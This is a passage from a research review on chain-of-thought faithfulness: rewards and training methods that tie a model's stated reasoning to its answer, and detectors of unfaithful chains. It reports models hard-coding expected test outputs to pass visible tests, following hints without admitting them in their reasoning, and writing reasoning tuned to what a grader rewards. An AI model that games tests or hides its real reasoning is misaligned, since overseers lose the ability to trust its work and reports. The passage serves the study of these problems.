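The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the answer reward. Training on either one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model rewarded for SR could just copy the question into its chain, so that the verifier no longer needs to see the question separately. Scores still improved on a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question.

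This reward is a single number for each chain, so training can strengthen the link between chain and answer without assigning credit to individual steps. But neither CIR nor SR measures whether a step is true, so a model that misreads a date and then reasons carefully from it could score well on both.

### Easy questions and hard ones

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) suggests why the results vary so much between tasks. Jia and Mu took chains that led to right answers, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

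| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy was 86.5% on school arithmetic (GSM8K), 74.8% on general knowledge (MMLU) and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The lower its accuracy on a dataset, the more often it followed the error.

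Differences in the kind of error between the datasets don't explain the pattern. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task, Gemma went wrong 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Within MMLU, the question format and kinds of error were the same across subjects, but the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

The rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people relabelled a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The three datasets stayed in the same order, with rates of 0%, 15% and 24%.

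A model that recovers from an inserted error may have read the false step, noticed the problem and recomputed, rather than ignored its chain. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recovery from explicit correction, but the silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. Only the rate of wrong answers is reliable. Removing steps instead of corrupting them has a similar weakness, because a model that reaches its answer by two routes will look as if it needs neither, as *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out.

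In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small classifiers to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations partway through the chain. On MMLU questions, the classifiers could predict the answer long before another language model could do so from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the classifiers' and the language model's predictions improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a noticeable gap remained for GPT-OSS.

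This suggests that, in training, an outcome reward penalizes false steps most reliably when the model needs the chain to reach its answer. A false step on a hard question tends to lead to a wrong answer, which lowers the reward, but on an easy question the model gets the answer right anyway and the reward doesn't change. A reward for supported steps can still reduce unsupported steps in the chains for easy questions, but it may have little effect on how the model answers. No study here tests this directly.

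### Can a detector tell from a single chain?

Most of these results are averages over many chains, but *FaithCoT-Bench* tests whether a method can recognise an individual chain as process-unfaithful. It contains more than 1,000 chains from four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on logic, mathematics, biomedical questions and common misconceptions.

Two annotators sorted the unfaithful chains into two kinds. In 42% of cases, the reasoning was post-hoc, meaning that the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen. A typical sign is that the chain argues at length for one option and barely mentions the others. The other 58% were spurious chains, whose steps read well but don't connect to the question or the answer, most often because the model jumps to a conclusion. The steps in the triangle example are false, but they lead to the answer, so that chain has neither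 fault.

The annotators judged 185 of the 790 chains with right answers unfaithful (23%), along with 204 of the 393 with wrong answers (52%). They judged the other 189 chains with wrong answers faithful, since a chain can accurately show how the model reached a wrong answer.

The next table averages the detectors' F1 scores over the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Average F1 |
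|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Remove steps and see if the answer changes | 36 |
| Make the model answer early | 41 |
| Add a mistake and see if the answer changes | 45 |
| Language model judging each step | 55 |
| Language model judging the whole chain | 62 |

The judge that read the whole chain did better than the one that inspected each step. *FaithCoT-Bench* attributes this to the step judge tending to treat errors as unfaithfulness, even though a model can reveal its real reasoning and still be wrong.

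The ranking favours judges that read text, however, because the labels also come from reading text. The annotators had no access to the models' computations. They looked for signs such as gaps and reversals, and a language model with similar instructions will look for the same signs. In one example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. The model explains in its chain that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concludes that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators marked this as an unexplained reversal, though a reversal is hard to see in the text. Tests that intervene on the chain may score badly partly because they measure something else. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier evidence that different faithfulness measures disagree on the same data.

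*FaithCoT-Bench* also concludes that unfaithful chains are harder to detect in stronger models. The whole-chain judge's F1 averaged 72 on the two smaller open models and 52 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. But the F1 of random guessing also fell, from 40 to 25, because unfaithful chains were rarer in the second pair. The judge's lead over guessing shrank only slightly, from 32 points to 28.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

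*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a chain as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain rather than bypassing it. This involves three conditions: the chain must largely determine the answer (sufficiency), the prompt must add little once the chain is known (completeness), and changing the chain must change the answer (necessity). Despite its name, the SR measure of Yu and colleagues is closer to completeness in this sense than to sufficiency.

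Their main measure of necessity uses gradients:

$$\frac{G_{\text{chain}}}{G_{\text{prompt}} + G_{\text{chain}} + G_{\text{answer}}}$$

Each $G$ adds up how sensitive the answer's loss is to small changes in each token of that part of the text. The corresponding share for the prompt measures the direct route. Because $G$ is a sum, a longer chain can score higher just by having more tokens.

The measures correctly ranked two models by how often they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer (89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B). With only two models, a random ranking would be right half the time. An alternative measure of necessity, based on hiding the chain from the model, ranked them in the wrong order.

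The training method uses the same rollouts, rewards and advantages as GRPO and changes only how the model learns from them. Jia and colleagues tried four versions.

| Version | Change during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | They can, but the model doesn't learn through that connection |
| CoT Gradient | Only the chain's tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights |
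| FACT | The model trains with a disturbed internal representation of the prompt |

In the first experiment, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary GRPO taught the model to follow the guess even when it was wrong, but the chain of thought seldom mentioned the guess. All four versions made the chain mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

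In the second, Gemma3-4B had to repair programs, and its reward depended on tests it could see. With every method, nearly all the programs passed those tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones, because the model often hard-coded the expected outputs instead of fixing the bug. After ordinary GRPO, the chain almost never showed this shortcut. After training with three of the four versions (all but the gradient mask), the chain often showed it, but the model still used it. In the paper's example, the chain contains the table of expected outputs that the answer then repeats, so some of the measured dependence on the chain may just be copying.

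To test whether the effect carries over to a new situation, the last experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, then gave it problems with wrong hints. The model trained with CoT Gradient matched the one trained with ordinary GRPO in accuracy on problems without hints, and it followed wrong hints about as often. But it kept acknowledging the hints in its chain of thought, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO did so less and less as training progressed.

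In the code experiment, greater process faithfulness produced chains that openly set out a bad solution, so a correctness judge should reject them. A reward for sound steps would discourage such chains. In this case, getting the model to reason well conflicts with getting it to show how it reasoned.

### Does grading the chain teach a model to write for the grader?

A common objection to any reward computed from the chain is that the model may learn to write what the grader rewards, making the chain a poorer guide to its reasoning. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains during part of some models' training and found no sign of substantial harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepted this conclusion but noted that the evidence couldn't rule out subtler effects.

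The objection applies in principle to both pooled and step-level scores, since both reward the model for the text of its chain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models trained with step-level supervision that wrote intermediate conclusions the reward model rated as sound but that had no bearing on the answer. A single score for the whole chain can also fail. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models that work with images and text a reward only when the answer was right and the chain was consistent with it, and training collapsed, with the models relying on shortcuts.

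Step-level rewards probably exert stronger pressure than a pooled score, because they act directly on a flagged sentence, while a pooled score dilutes that sentence's effect. The model should therefore learn the judge's preferences, including any mistaken ones, faster from step-level rewards. However, a pooled score can also exert strong pressure when all the answers in a group score the same. None of the studies here compares how the two kinds of reward affect process faithfulness when the judge is the same.

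The judge's criteria may matter more than how finely it scores. Grading how good the reasoning looks puts optimization pressure on everything the model writes, while only checking claims against a passage limits that pressure to those claims.

Answer-only rewards avoid the direct form of the problem because no grader reads the chain. The chain can still be uninformative, as the futoshiki placeholder shows, and Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs can also change its chains. Jia and colleagues' method also needs no grader for the chain. It made the chains more revealing in all three of their experiments, although the largest model they trained had 12 billion parameters.
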